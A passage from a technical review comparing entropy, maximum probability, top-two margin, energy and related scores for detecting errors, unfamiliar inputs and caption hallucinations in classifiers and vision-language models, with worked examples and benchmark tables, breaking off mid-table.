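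The top-two margin has at least two origins. Franc and colleagues credit a 1990 paper by LeCun and others with a reject rule for neural networks that thresholds either the largest output or the gap between the two largest. Rejection already had a practical use in reading postcodes, where *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) reported a 1% error rate after rejecting about 9% of digits.

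The other origin is active learning, in which a model chooses the examples that people should label next. In *An Analysis of Active Learning Strategies for Sequence Labeling Tasks*, Settles and Craven (2008) attribute the margin strategy to Scheffer and colleagues (2001), who selected examples with a small gap between the two most likely labellings. Settles and Craven compare this strategy with entropy and with "least confidence", one minus the probability of the most likely labelling.

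In active learning, a good score finds examples that will teach the model something, which are not necessarily the ones it is most likely to get wrong. Settles and Craven warn that the most uncertain example may be an outlier whose label would do little to improve the model on other examples. They also object to dividing a sequence's total entropy by its length, because a long sequence may contain more to learn. A hallucination detector does not need to avoid outliers, because a false caption needs checking whether the photograph is unusual or common.

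Settles and Craven also state that entropy over the two best labellings, rescaled to sum to one, is equivalent to margin. That is true only if the margin uses the rescaled probabilities too. If the two best candidates have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10 for one answer and 0.60 and 0.35 for another, the plain margins are 0.20 and 0.25, so the first answer looks more doubtful. After rescaling, the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25 for the first answer and 0.63 and 0.37 for the second, so the second looks more doubtful.

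### When the model's probabilities are wrong

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact posteriors, which no one has in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. If a model regularly overstates the probability of "chair", a user could require a probability of 0.95 for chairs and 0.80 for other objects.

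When a model's probabilities are wrong, entropy or margin may rank answers better than maximum probability. For example, the previous section compared photographs with logits of 10, 9 and 0 and of 10, 8.5 and 8.5. At a temperature of 1, their top probabilities are 0.73 and 0.69 and their margins are 0.46 and 0.54. If the model is underconfident, and the true chances of being right are those at a temperature of 0.4, they are 0.92 and 0.96. Margin then correctly ranks the second photograph as safer, while maximum probability favors the first.

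When a model is overconfident, entropy can detect errors better than maximum probability or top-two margin. Suppose that in one case the model gives its top answer 0.90 and a single rival 0.10. In another, it gives its top answer 0.92 and spreads the remaining 0.08 evenly over 80 rivals. Suppose also that the true posterior is what the model would produce at twice the temperature, which means taking the square root of every probability and rescaling. The top answer is then correct with probability 0.75 in the first case and about 0.27 in the second. Entropy ranks the second answer as riskier, while maximum probability and margin rank it as safer.

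| | Maximum probability | Margin | Entropy (nats) | True chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rival | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 80 rivals | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.27 |

Maximum probability and margin both rate the answer that is usually wrong as more reliable, while entropy favors the other because it gives weight to the many small alternatives to which the model assigns too little probability. So if entropy beats maximum probability in an experiment, that is evidence that the model's probabilities are not the true posterior, or that the labels mark something other than whether the top answer is wrong. Either explanation is consistent with Chow's result.

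### An image that fits no candidate

The softmax keeps only the differences between raw scores, because adding a constant to every score multiplies every term by the same factor, which cancels. This is why four bad captions with a best CLIP similarity of 0.15 got the same probabilities in the previous section as four with a best similarity of 0.30. Tuning the temperature or the threshold cannot separate the two sets of captions, and neither can any formula that takes only the probabilities as input.

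The largest raw score does separate them, at 0.30 against 0.15, but it is useful only if raw scores are comparable between images. CLIP's cosine similarities at least have a fixed scale. A language model's logits are less reliable here because the standard training loss depends only on the probabilities, and adding a constant to every logit doesn't change those.

### A true answer missing from the list

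Probabilities normalised over a candidate set are conditional on the right answer being in the set. Suppose a photograph shows a fox, and a model that considered every animal would give "fox" 0.70, "dog" 0.24, "cat" 0.04 and "horse" 0.02. If the candidate set omits "fox", dividing the other probabilities by their total of 0.30 raises "dog" to 0.80, "cat" to 0.13 and "horse" to 0.07. Under Chow's rule with an abstention penalty of 0.25, the model would now answer "dog", which has a 76% chance of being wrong according to the original probabilities.

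In general, if the omitted answers have a total probability of q, the list inflates every other probability by a factor of 1/(1 − q). The scores cannot reveal q, because a photograph in which "dog" really has a probability of 0.80 would produce the same scores. A "none of these" option helps only if the model assigns the missing probability to it. Yes/no questions avoid the problem because one of the two answers must be right, but sampling does not, because an answer that the model never produces is missing from the set, as "fox" was from the list.

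### Two correct wordings

The paraphrase problem from the previous section causes false alarms instead of missed errors. If a model gives "couch" 0.48, "sofa" 0.47 and "bench" 0.05, the margin is only 0.01, though the photograph plainly shows a couch.

If k wordings share a probability of m equally, each has probability m/k, the top-two margin is zero, and the entropy is m log k higher than if a single wording had all of m. For example, five wordings that share a probability of 0.95 add 1.53 nats of entropy.

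Half of all people may well write "couch" and half "sofa", so the model's 0.48 for "couch" can be an accurate forecast of the next word. Chow's assumption that exactly one candidate is right fails here because both words are right. The expected loss from writing "couch" is one minus the total probability of all the candidates that would make it true, which is 0.05 here. Semantic entropy partly accounts for this by grouping answers that mean the same thing, but the second model that groups them can make mistakes.

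### A strong language prior

The language prior can give a false answer a high probability, which makes it look safe. Suppose 95% of the bananas in a model's training text are yellow, so the prior odds are 19 to 1 for yellow, and a photograph of a green banana favours green by 100 to 1. Bayes' rule gives odds of 100 to 19 for green, a probability of 0.84. If the model makes too little use of the image and treats the evidence for green as only 4 to 1, the odds become 19 to 4 for yellow, and the model answers "yellow" with a probability of 0.83.

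This answer would look fairly safe on all three scores, because they measure how strongly the model favors one answer, whether the text or the image is the reason. Gumaan (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models*, makes the same point about text models, which may give a guess high probability because of learned patterns. Detecting the problem requires information beyond the answer's probability distribution, such as what the model answers when the image is removed.

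A prior can help when the evidence is weak. In a dark photograph where a banana's colour is barely visible, "yellow" is the best answer, and a probability of 0.95 may be well calibrated. The prior causes hallucinations when it outweighs evidence that was clear enough to determine the answer.

This blind spot also limits a recent mathematical guarantee for entropy. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) combine the mean and maximum of a text's token entropies and compare them with entropies from text labelled as faithful. They prove that the chance of a wrong verdict shrinks exponentially as the text gets longer. The proof assumes that hallucinated text has a higher mean and a higher maximum entropy than faithful text. That assumption can fail in the green banana example, because a confident false word has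 low entropy. The proof also treats token entropies as independent draws from one distribution, which Villani and colleagues acknowledge is not strictly true but expect to hold approximately.

Even where the assumptions hold, captions are too short for the guarantee to be useful. The bound on the false-alarm rate is exp(−2mδ²/(log d)²), where m is the number of tokens, d is the vocabulary size and δ is how far the chosen cut-off for mean entropy lies above the faithful average. For a 20-token caption, a vocabulary of 32,000 and a δ of 0.2 nats, the bound is 0.99. Lowering it to 0.05 would take about 4,000 tokens. Computing entropy over only the 20 most likely tokens at each step replaces log d with log 20 and reduces the requirement to about 340 tokens, still far more than a caption contains. The actual false-alarm rate may be much lower than the bound, but only experiments can establish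 that.

### Calibration is not ranking

A model with the same confidence in every answer can be perfectly calibrated and still useless for finding errors. Calibration requires average accuracy to match confidence at each confidence level, but it does not require confidence to vary between answers.

Three hypothetical models make the difference plain. Each is right on 90% of its answers, and each is perfectly calibrated.

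| Confidence | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 on every answer | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.98 on half, 0.82 on half | 0 | 0.72 |
| 1.00 on 80%, 0.50 on 20% | 0 | 0.94 |

The third model concentrates all its errors in a fifth of its answers, so a user can avoid every error by dropping that fifth.

Squaring every confidence of the third model turns 0.50 into 0.25 and raises the calibration error from 0 to 0.05. The AUROC stays at 0.94, as it would under any strictly increasing distortion. But the squaring can change decisions made by Chow's rule with a fixed threshold. At a threshold of 0.4, the rule would accept the fifth of answers with confidence 0.50 before the squaring and reject them afterwards.

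Chow's rule also requires the true posterior, which is a stronger condition than calibration, so showing that a model is calibrated does not prove that maximum probability is its best detector. Suppose a model gives its top candidate a probability of 0.90 on each of 1,000 questions and is right on 900, which makes its confidence calibrated. It is right on 475 of the 500 questions with a single strong rival (a 5% error rate) and on 425 of the 500 with many weak rivals (a 15% error rate). Entropy can separate these two groups, but maximum probability cannot, because it is 0.90 for every question.

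### What the Kalai results imply for detection

Two theoretical results on hallucination might seem to rule out detecting it by confidence. Sarkar and Das summarise the first, by Kalai and Vempala, as a lower limit on how often a calibrated language model hallucinates. The limit depends on "monofacts", facts that appear only once in the model's training data. The idea goes back to the Good–Turing estimate, which uses the share of observations seen exactly once to estimate the probability that the next one is new. A model cannot have learned facts absent from its training data, but a calibrated model still spreads some probability over statements of that kind.

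The result sets a lower limit on how often a model hallucinates, but detection depends on which statements are hallucinated. The three models in the last table all have an error rate of 10%, so all would satisfy a lower limit of 10%, yet their AUROCs range from 0.50 to 0.94. The bound therefore does not determine whether confidence can identify hallucinations. It also does not imply that making a model less calibrated would make it more truthful, because squaring the third model's confidences ruined its calibration without changing any of its answers.

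The bound also concerns facts that a model must learn from its training data. The missing bowl is a different kind of error, because the photograph contains all the information needed to avoid it. A model could be trained on data with a high rate of monofacts about obscure people and still describe kitchens correctly.

Sarkar and Das describe the second result, from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025), as a generalisation that ties errors in generated text to errors in yes/no classification. Like the first, it relates error rates over a whole population of statements, and it does not determine how well entropy, maximum probability or margin will rank a particular model's captions.

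Kalai and colleagues also argue, in the same summary, for evaluations that tolerate "I don't know". An ordinary accuracy test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. Abstaining therefore scores the same as an error, so in Chow's rule c is 1, the threshold is 0, and a model maximises its score by always guessing. If a wrong answer instead loses three points, an answer with probability p of being right earns p − 3(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p exceeds 0.75. A model can then raise its score by abstaining when its confidence is low, but only if its confidence is lower on wrong answers.

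## Evidence from classifiers on errors, calibration and unfamiliar inputs

Researchers studying hallucination adopted entropy, maximum probability and margin from work on classifiers, which are networks that choose one label from a fixed list. Hendrycks and Gimpel asked whether a classifier's maximum probability can reveal wrong labels and out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike those the network was trained on. Without changing the networks, they recorded the maximum probability for each test example and measured how well it separated right answers from wrong ones.

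| Task | Error rate | Mean top probability on wrong answers | AUROC for spotting errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.7% | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Small photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 5.0% | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 20.7% | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 11.9% | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Newsgroup posts, 15 topics | 7.3% | 0.53 | 0.89 |
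| Parts of speech in newspaper text | 3.7% | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Parts of speech in tweets | 12.6% | 0.69 | 0.89 |

Wrong answers on CIFAR-10 had an average top probability of 0.80, but the AUROC was still 0.93 because right answers usually had higher probabilities (third and fourth columns). At face value, an average of 0.80 means that four in five of those wrong answers should have been right. Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that a softmax probability is misleading on its own but useful when compared with the probabilities of other examples. Flagging only answers below 0.5 would miss many of the errors, but a threshold chosen from labelled examples could catch most of them.

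The film-review classifier has only two labels, so its AUROC of 0.82 also holds for entropy and margin. A footnote in the same paper gives some evidence about entropy on the other tasks. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the softmax distribution from a uniform one gave results highly correlated with those of maximum probability. With K labels, this divergence equals log K minus the entropy, so on any one task it ranks examples exactly as entropy does.

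Results on unfamiliar inputs were similar. The CIFAR-10 classifier's top probability separated its test photographs from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 0.95. The digit classifier gave random noise an average top probability of 0.91, but the AUROC was still 0.90 because most real digits scored higher. The weakest result came from a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text. On words from web logs, its average top probability was 0.93 and its AUROC was only 0.61, compared with 0.80 for tweets. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute the low AUROC to web logs being close in style to newspapers.

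In speech, they tested only unfamiliar inputs, since a transcript is seldom simply right or wrong. For a network that recognises speech sounds, AUROC was between 0.98 and 1.00 when they mixed in noise from trains, restaurants or streets, and 0.85 when they switched to Chinese speech. These results depended on removing the logit for the "blank" output before applying the softmax. The network is trained to output a blank at most moments, and the blank's high probability hid the differences between normal and noisy speech.

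The paper recommended that researchers compare new detectors with maximum probability computed from their own classifiers, and this comparison became common. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) calls maximum probability "arguably" the most popular confidence estimator and lists the softmax margin and negative entropy among the alternatives. *VOLTA* (2026) still describes maximum probability as the simplest and most widely used baseline for out-of-distribution detection.

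### Overconfidence and temperature scaling

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) measured how far networks' predicted probabilities were from their accuracy in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Work from 2005 had found neural networks well calibrated on two-class tasks. On CIFAR-100, LeNet, a small network of an older design, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.9%, while ResNet-110, a much more accurate network with 110 layers, had an ECE of 16.5% and was mainly overconfident. Most of the networks they tested had an ECE between 4% and 10%.

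Their explanation starts from the training loss, which is −log of the probability given to the correct label. Once a network labels nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower this loss by becoming more confident. Raising the correct label's probability from 0.99 to 0.999 cuts the loss from 0.010 to 0.001 without changing the network's answer. In one training run, the loss on test images rose while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%, so the network's probabilities got worse even as it chose the right label more often. Deeper and wider networks had higher calibration errors, as did networks trained with less weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Guo and colleagues did not claim that these choices caused the overconfidence.

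Temperature scaling corrects much of a network's miscalibration with a single number. The user finds the temperature T that minimises the average −log probability of the correct labels on labelled examples the network was not trained on, which takes a fraction of a second. Overconfident networks need a T above 1. If the logits of two candidates differ by 4, for instance, the top probability falls from 0.98 at T = 1 to 0.88 at T = 2.

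Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%. It reduced the ECE of a 152-layer network on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, from 5.5% to 1.9%. More flexible corrections did no better. Guo and colleagues tried a separate scale for each class, but the scales came out almost equal. They also fitted a full matrix of weights, which overfitted the small set of labelled examples and raised the ECE on CIFAR-100 to 25.5%. On one set of news stories, where the ECE was already 0.85%, temperature scaling raised it slightly to 0.91%.

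*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still presents temperature scaling as the simplest and most effective correction to apply after training, and says that it preserves the ranking of predictions. This is true of the labels within one prediction, so the top label for a photograph stays the same, but changing the temperature can alter how different photographs rank by confidence whenever there are more than two labels. The fall from 16.5% to 1.3% is therefore no evidence that the scaled probabilities are better at picking out errors.

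Calibration research also established what most papers mean by "confidence". Guo and colleagues treat a network as producing a label and the chance that the label is right, and they use the top softmax probability as that chance. The expected calibration error (ECE) they report uses no other part of the softmax distribution, so a study that reports ECE in this form uses maximum probability as its confidence score.

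### Energy and maximum logit

The softmax discards the overall level of the logits, but two later scores keep it. The first is the maximum logit, the largest raw score before the softmax. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) proposed it as the new baseline for classifiers with many labels, after tests on ImageNet and Places365, a collection of scenes. According to the paper, researchers had overlooked its value because earlier tests used small sets of labels.

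A likely reason is that long lists of classes contain near-duplicates. If a photograph clearly shows a terrier and the list has two similar terrier breeds, both with a logit of 12, the maximum probability is at most 0.5. The maximum logit is still 12, which indicates a familiar kind of picture.

The second score, from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), combines all the logits:

energy = −log Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

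Low energy indicates a familiar input. Negative energy is the log of the sum of the exponentiated logits. At a temperature of 1, that sum is the denominator of the softmax, so negative energy equals the top logit minus log p₍₁₎. The paper compares a familiar photograph with a picture of a house number that the classifier was not trained to label. Their maximum probabilities are 1.00 and 0.99, while their negative energies are 11.19 and 7.11. At probabilities this close to 1, log p₍₁₎ is almost zero, so the top logits must have been about 11.2 and 7.1. For confident predictions, negative energy and maximum logit are nearly the same score.

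### Matching images to class names

CLIP, which measures how well an image matches a text, made it possible to classify images without training a classifier. In *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022) turned each class name into a sentence such as "this is a photo of a dog", computed the cosine similarity between the image and every sentence, and applied the softmax. They called the largest resulting probability maximum concept matching. This is the maximum probability formula with CLIP's similarities in place of a classifier's logits.

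For CLIP, an image counts as "out-of-distribution" if it shows none of the classes the user listed, as *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) explains. An ordinary photograph of a fox, for example, is out-of-distribution for a list of dog breeds. The term has a different meaning here because CLIP was trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts, which probably included most everyday objects. Detecting out-of-distribution images therefore tests for the missing-candidate problem described in the previous section.

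Ming and colleagues set the temperature to 1, far above the 0.01 to 0.05 that Sarkar and Das used to sharpen similarities. CLIP's similarities differ by only a few hundredths, so at a temperature of 1 the probabilities are almost equal. With 100 classes, even a uniform distribution gives each one 0.010, and the detection threshold in one of their experiments was about 0.011. As a statement of confidence that number is useless. As a ranking it works, and a short calculation explains why. When the similarities are close together,

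log p₍₁₎ ≈ s₍₁₎ − (average similarity) − log K

The score therefore ranks images by how far their best similarity is above their average similarity. For example, one image might have a best similarity of 0.26 and an average of 0.18, and another a best of 0.27 and an average of 0.23. The second image has the higher raw maximum, but the first scores higher on maximum concept matching because its best similarity is further above its average.

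Subtracting the average helped a lot on long lists of classes. When ImageNet's 1,000 classes were the familiar ones, the raw maximum similarity averaged an AUROC of 0.836 over four sets of unfamiliar images, and maximum concept matching averaged 0.908. On lists of car models, foods or pets, the two were about equal. In the experiment where Ming and colleagues tried both temperatures, 10 did about as well as 1, as expected from the formula, since both are high enough for the approximation to hold.

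They also prove that the softmax lowers the rate of false acceptances if the temperature is above a bound, which they estimate at 0.65 for one experiment. This estimate is very sensitive to the threshold, because it contains the difference between 100 times the threshold and 1. If the threshold was 0.0106 instead of 0.0110, the bound is 1.05 and the theorem no longer covers a temperature of 1. The measured AUROCs support the method better than the proof does.

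In the same comparison, energy did well on an ordinary classifier that Ming and colleagues trained on CLIP's image features. Its average AUROC was 0.923, compared with 0.820 for maximum probability, and slightly higher than that of maximum concept matching without a trained classifier. They attribute the reversal to training, which already drives a classifier's logits far apart, so that the softmax exaggerates the gaps, whereas CLIP's similarities are nearly equal and need something to bring out the differences. With a larger version of CLIP, training the classifier raised accuracy on familiar images from 73% to 84%, yet the AUROC of maximum probability was 0.857, compared with 0.915 for concept matching without the classifier.

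### Where the scores stand in 2025 and 2026

Later tests use unfamiliar images that are harder to tell from familiar ones. In *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, which introduced their own method, LogitGap, Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) compared the scores on CLIP and on a classifier trained from scratch. They reported AUROC and the share of unfamiliar images that pass when the threshold lets 95% of familiar images pass. A lower share is better.

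| Score | AUROC: CLIP, 1,000 ImageNet classes | AUROC: CLIP, 100 ImageNet classes | AUROC: classifier, CIFAR-10 | Unfamiliar images passed: classifier, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.772 | 0.904 | 0.898 | 37.2% |
| Maximum logit | 0.770 | 0.901 | 0.899 | 48.2% |
| Energy | 0.748 | 0.891 | 0.900 | 48.3% |
| LogitGap | 0.792 | 0.914 | 0.906 | 34.9% |

Ming and colleagues obtained 0.908 with the same CLIP model as in the first column, so the drop to 0.772 reflects the harder images. Maximum probability compares well with the two older alternatives. On CIFAR-10 all three have practically the same AUROC, but at the 95% threshold the share of unfamiliar images accepted is 11 percentage points lower with maximum probability.

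LogitGap is the average difference between the top logit and the next N − 1 logits. It can be computed from the full list of probabilities, because the difference between two logits is the log of the ratio of their probabilities, multiplied by T. Liang and colleagues argue that LogitGap keeps information about the size of the logits that the softmax loses, but adding a constant to every logit changes neither LogitGap nor the softmax probabilities. LogitGap's lead over maximum probability therefore comes from a better formula applied to the same information, not from the overall level of the logits, which energy and maximum logit retain.

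The comparison does not include the top-two margin, but the results for different values of N are relevant to it. With N = 2, LogitGap is the gap between the two largest logits, which is similar to the margin but depends on the ratio of the top two probabilities instead of their difference. On the 100 ImageNet classes, detection was worse when N was very small and best when N was between 20 and 50. This suggests that comparing the top class with only the second is not enough when there are many classes. The standard setting of N is 20% of the number of classes, which would be 2 for CIFAR-10. If Liang and colleagues used that setting there, the 0.906 in the table is a result for the top-two logit gap and is evidence that it works well when there are few classes.

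In *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026), which tests classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, entropy detects unfamiliar images slightly better than maximum probability. With ordinary training, entropy had an AUROC of 0.862 against CIFAR-100 images and maximum probability had 0.861. Against images of house numbers, the figures were 0.884 and 0.882. Entropy was ahead in all twelve comparisons in the paper's table, but only by 0.0015 to 0.0054. Training had a much larger effect. The paper's new training method raised the AUROC of entropy on house numbers from 0.884 to 0.949. Even repeating ordinary training from a different random start shifted it by several hundredths, because some runs produced classifiers that labelled house numbers confidently. The choice between entropy and maximum probability hardly matters here, as Hendrycks and Gimpel's footnote had suggested ten years earlier.

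In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025), scores that keep the level of the logits also tended to outperform softmax scores by only a small margin when there were few CIFAR-10 images to train on.

In the broadest of these benchmarks, *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) tested 22 scores on two kinds of image classifier, one trained from scratch and one pretrained on other images and then adapted. They evaluated how well the scores detected errors on familiar images separately from how well they detected unfamiliar images, which they sorted into near, middle and far using CLIP's measure of distance from the training images. Scores computed from the probabilities, including maximum probability and a generalised form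 of entropy, were best at detecting errors on both classifiers, but other scores were better at detecting unfamiliar images. On the classifier trained from scratch, energy and maximum logit most consistently did best for near images, while scores based on the geometry of the network's internal features did best as the distance grew. On the adapted classifier, the best scores for middle and far images were mostly those that measure how poorly the typical patterns in the training features can reconstruct a new image's features.

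Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier call energy and maximum logit "margin-based", but the scores they list do not include the top-two margin. *Generative Cross-Entropy* also omits it. Current work on out-of-distribution detection has largely not measured how well the margin performs, and the closest test is LogitGap with N = 2.

### Why an unfamiliar input is a different target

A classifier always mislabels an image whose class is not on its list, because none of the available labels is right. A captioning model can write any words, so it may describe an unfamiliar photograph correctly. It may also mention a bowl that isn't there when captioning a photograph of an ordinary kitchen.

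How much this matters depends on how many hallucinations occur on familiar images. Suppose a model captions 1,000 photographs, 100 of them unfamiliar, and hallucinates in 30 captions of unfamiliar photographs and 70 captions of familiar ones. A detector that flagged all the unfamiliar photographs and no others would have an AUROC of 1 for unfamiliarity. It would catch 30 of the 100 hallucinations and flag 70 faithful captions, so its AUROC for hallucination would be 0.61.

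A second speech experiment by Hendrycks and Gimpel shows that detecting unfamiliar inputs is different from detecting errors. They added noise to recordings and tested a different type of network, which mislabelled 29.7% of the sound frames in the clean recordings and 30.4% in the noisy ones. Maximum probability was poor at detecting the noisy recordings, with an AUROC that averaged 0.80 and fell as low as 0.68 for restaurant noise. A small extra network that they trained to recognise distorted input averaged 0.97. But flagging every noisy recording would have been little help to a user who wants to know which labels are wrong, since the labels were almost as accurate as they were for clean recordings.

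Energy can fail in the opposite way. Suppose that for one photograph "dog" has a logit of 10 and every other label is far below, so the negative energy is 10.0. If "dog" and "wolf" both have a logit of 10 for a second photograph, the negative energy is 10.7. The second photograph therefore scores as more familiar, which is reasonable, because the network has found strong evidence for two animals it was trained on. But "dog" is now no more likely than "wolf", and maximum probability falls from nearly 1 to 0.5. Other detectors have a similar trade-off. *VOLTA* cites earlier work in which many methods that improved on maximum probability for unfamiliar inputs got worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

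A hallucination is an error in the output, so results on error detection are a closer guide than results on out-of-distribution inputs, and plain probability scores remain competitive at detecting errors. Out-of-distribution results are most relevant when CLIP ranks a pool of captions and none fits the image. Even then they are an imperfect guide, because the unfamiliar images in these tests usually show something quite different from the listed classes, while a false caption may differ from a true one by a single word, such as "bowl".

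## Experiments on listed and sampled captions and answers

Sarkar and Das compared entropy, maximum probability and top-two margin on COCO Captions (everyday photographs with human-written captions), VQAv2 (questions about photographs, with short answers) and AudioCaps (captions of sounds from YouTube clips). They calculated all three scores for each item over a set of candidate captions or answers.

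Sarkar and Das took the probabilities from three combinations of existing networks. Two used Whisper for the sounds, the language model T5 for the text, and either CLIP or the similar network SigLIP for the images. The third combined CLIP and Whisper with BLIP, which writes captions for images, so they did not use it for AudioCaps. Whisper is a speech recogniser, so it is an odd choice for clips of dogs, engines and rain.

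| Score | COCO Captions, AUROC / AUPRC | VQAv2, AUROC / AUPRC | AudioCaps, AUROC / AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.81 / 0.79 | 0.78 / 0.75 | 0.74 / 0.70 |
| Maximum probability | 0.82 / 0.81 | 0.80 / 0.77 | 0.76 / 0.72 |
| Top-two margin | 0.83 / 0.82 | 0.81 / 0.78 | 0.77 / 0.74 |
| Sarkar and Das's own score | 0.86 / 0.84 | 0.84 / 0.81 | 0.80 / 0.77 |

Margin came out ahead of maximum probability, and maximum probability ahead of entropy, on every dataset. All of the scores did worst on sound.

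Sarkar and Das's own score compares the answer a model gave with the nearest answer in the candidate set. It smooths the model's probability for each over similar answers, and uses only answers in the set to calculate the candidate's probability. The score is the log of the candidate's probability minus the log of the given answer's probability, with negative results set to zero. If the candidate has a probability of 0.30 and the given answer 0.05, the score is log 6, or about 1.8.

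### What counted as a hallucination

Sarkar and Das define a hallucination as an output outside the set of plausible outputs, and state that their score is zero for every output in this set and positive for every output outside it. Such a score would have an AUROC of 1 if the labels followed the definition. Theirs reached 0.86 at best, so either the labels followed some other rule or the score they computed differs from the one in their theory. Neither their account of the experiments nor the appendix on the setup explains how they labelled the items, so it is unclear whether the 0.83 for margin on COCO measures how well it detects invented objects, captions that match no reference, or something else.

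The definition causes a further problem for the three simple scores, because Sarkar and Das computed them over the same set. Suppose the set for the kitchen photograph contains two true captions, "A dog asleep next to a stove" and "A brown dog lying on a kitchen floor", and the model writes the false caption with the bowl. That caption is outside the set, so its probability does not affect the scores. If the model gives the two true captions equal probability, all three scores flag the false caption, but only because two good descriptions are tied. If the model gives one true caption a much higher probability than the other, all three scores miss the false caption. The scores would work as intended if the set also contained false candidates, but then an output inside the set could be a hallucination, which the definition rules out.

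The simple scores are supposed to work without human-written references. If the candidates taken from a dataset included its human-written captions or answers, the scores depended on such references, and a user with only an image and a model could not reproduce the scores.

Sarkar and Das don't report what share of the items were hallucinated, but their table allows an estimate. If the scores of hallucinated and non-hallucinated items are normally distributed with equal variance, the pairs of AUROC and AUPRC are consistent with roughly 45% to 50% of items being in the positive class. The test set was therefore probably close to balanced, by selection or by construction. At the lower hallucination rates typical of short captions, the AUPRCs would be much lower.

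Sarkar and Das also do not report whether any of their data was synthetic, though the software substituted synthetic data whenever part of a dataset was unavailable. They give only a range for the temperature that sharpened the raw scores, although the exact value can affect the ranking of items. They pooled the detection results over the combinations of networks, so a reader cannot check whether margin was the best detector for each combination. They revised the paper three times between August and December 2025, and an early version named two quite different test sets, Hallu-PI and GraphEval.

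### Whether a gap of 0.01 means anything

The gaps between margin and maximum probability are all 0.01, and Sarkar and Das report neither the number of items nor any confidence intervals. A standard approximation shows how much an AUROC of A would vary from one sample of items to another:

variance = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of hallucinated and faithful items, Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). With 500 items of each kind and an AUROC of 0.80, the standard error is 0.014, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.77 to 0.83. The AUROCs of all three simple scores on COCO would fit inside an interval that wide.

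That comparison is too pessimistic, however, because all the scores come from the same items. A sample with hallucinations that are unusually easy to detect raises the AUROCs of both margin and maximum probability, so their difference varies less than either one alone. If r is the correlation between the two AUROCs over repeated samples, the standard error of the difference is 0.014 × √(2(1 − r)).

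| Correlation between the AUROCs | Standard error of the difference | A gap of 0.01, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 0.014 | 0.7 |
| 0.90 | 0.006 | 1.6 |
| 0.95 | 0.004 | 2.3 |

A gap usually needs to be about two standard errors to count as more than chance. With 1,000 items, a gap of 0.01 would reach two standard errors only if the two scores ranked the items very similarly. Margin and maximum probability often do, so the gap could be real, but only a paired test on the individual items would show whether it is. Rounding adds more uncertainty, since values reported as 0.82 and 0.83 could differ by anything from almost zero to almost 0.02.

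The three scores ranked in the same order on all three datasets, which is some evidence that they differ in quality. If they were equally good and their order on each dataset were random, the chance of getting the same order three times would be 1 in 36. But the experiments used the same networks and software on every dataset, so they are not three independent tests. For example, a temperature that happened to favour margin would favour it on all three.

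Many VQAv2 questions are yes/no questions. When the only candidates were "yes" and "no", all three scores ranked the answers identically, so any real difference between them on VQAv2 must come from questions with more candidates. Sarkar and Das's own score beat margin by 0.03. That gap is harder to attribute to chance, but it depends on the same unexplained labels.

### Abstaining from questions about images

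Maximum probability has been used for longer in visual question answering, where it helps decide when a model should abstain. Whitehead and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, tested models that chose from a fixed list of common answers. The best models answered over 71% of VQAv2 questions correctly. But when the models abstained below a threshold on maximum probability, they could answer fewer than 8% of the questions while keeping errors to 1% of the answers they gave. For one model, using a small network trained to predict whether an answer was correct more than doubled the share of questions it could answer at that error rate.

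A few confident errors are enough to miss a target of 1%. Because AUROC depends on the whole ranking, a detector can have a respectable AUROC and still rank some wrong answers among the most reliable.

In *Anatomy of a Lie*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four newer models that write their answers word by word. They used the hardest version of POPE, which asks about absent objects that often appear alongside the objects in the photograph, and MME, a broader benchmark that includes reading text in images, spatial relations and common sense. The models had to describe the relevant evidence in the image before answering. The two plain scores in the comparison were token entropy and negative log probability, which is close to maximum probability because a model usually writes its most likely token. The comparison also included semantic entropy, which required ten times as much computation,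 and CAD, the method that Xiong and colleagues propose.

| Benchmark and score | LLaVA-v1.6 | Idefics2 | Qwen2-VL | DeepSeek-VL2 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE: token entropy | 0.603 | 0.806 | 0.409 | 0.732 | 0.638 |
| POPE: negative log probability | 0.604 | 0.832 | 0.428 | 0.710 | 0.644 |
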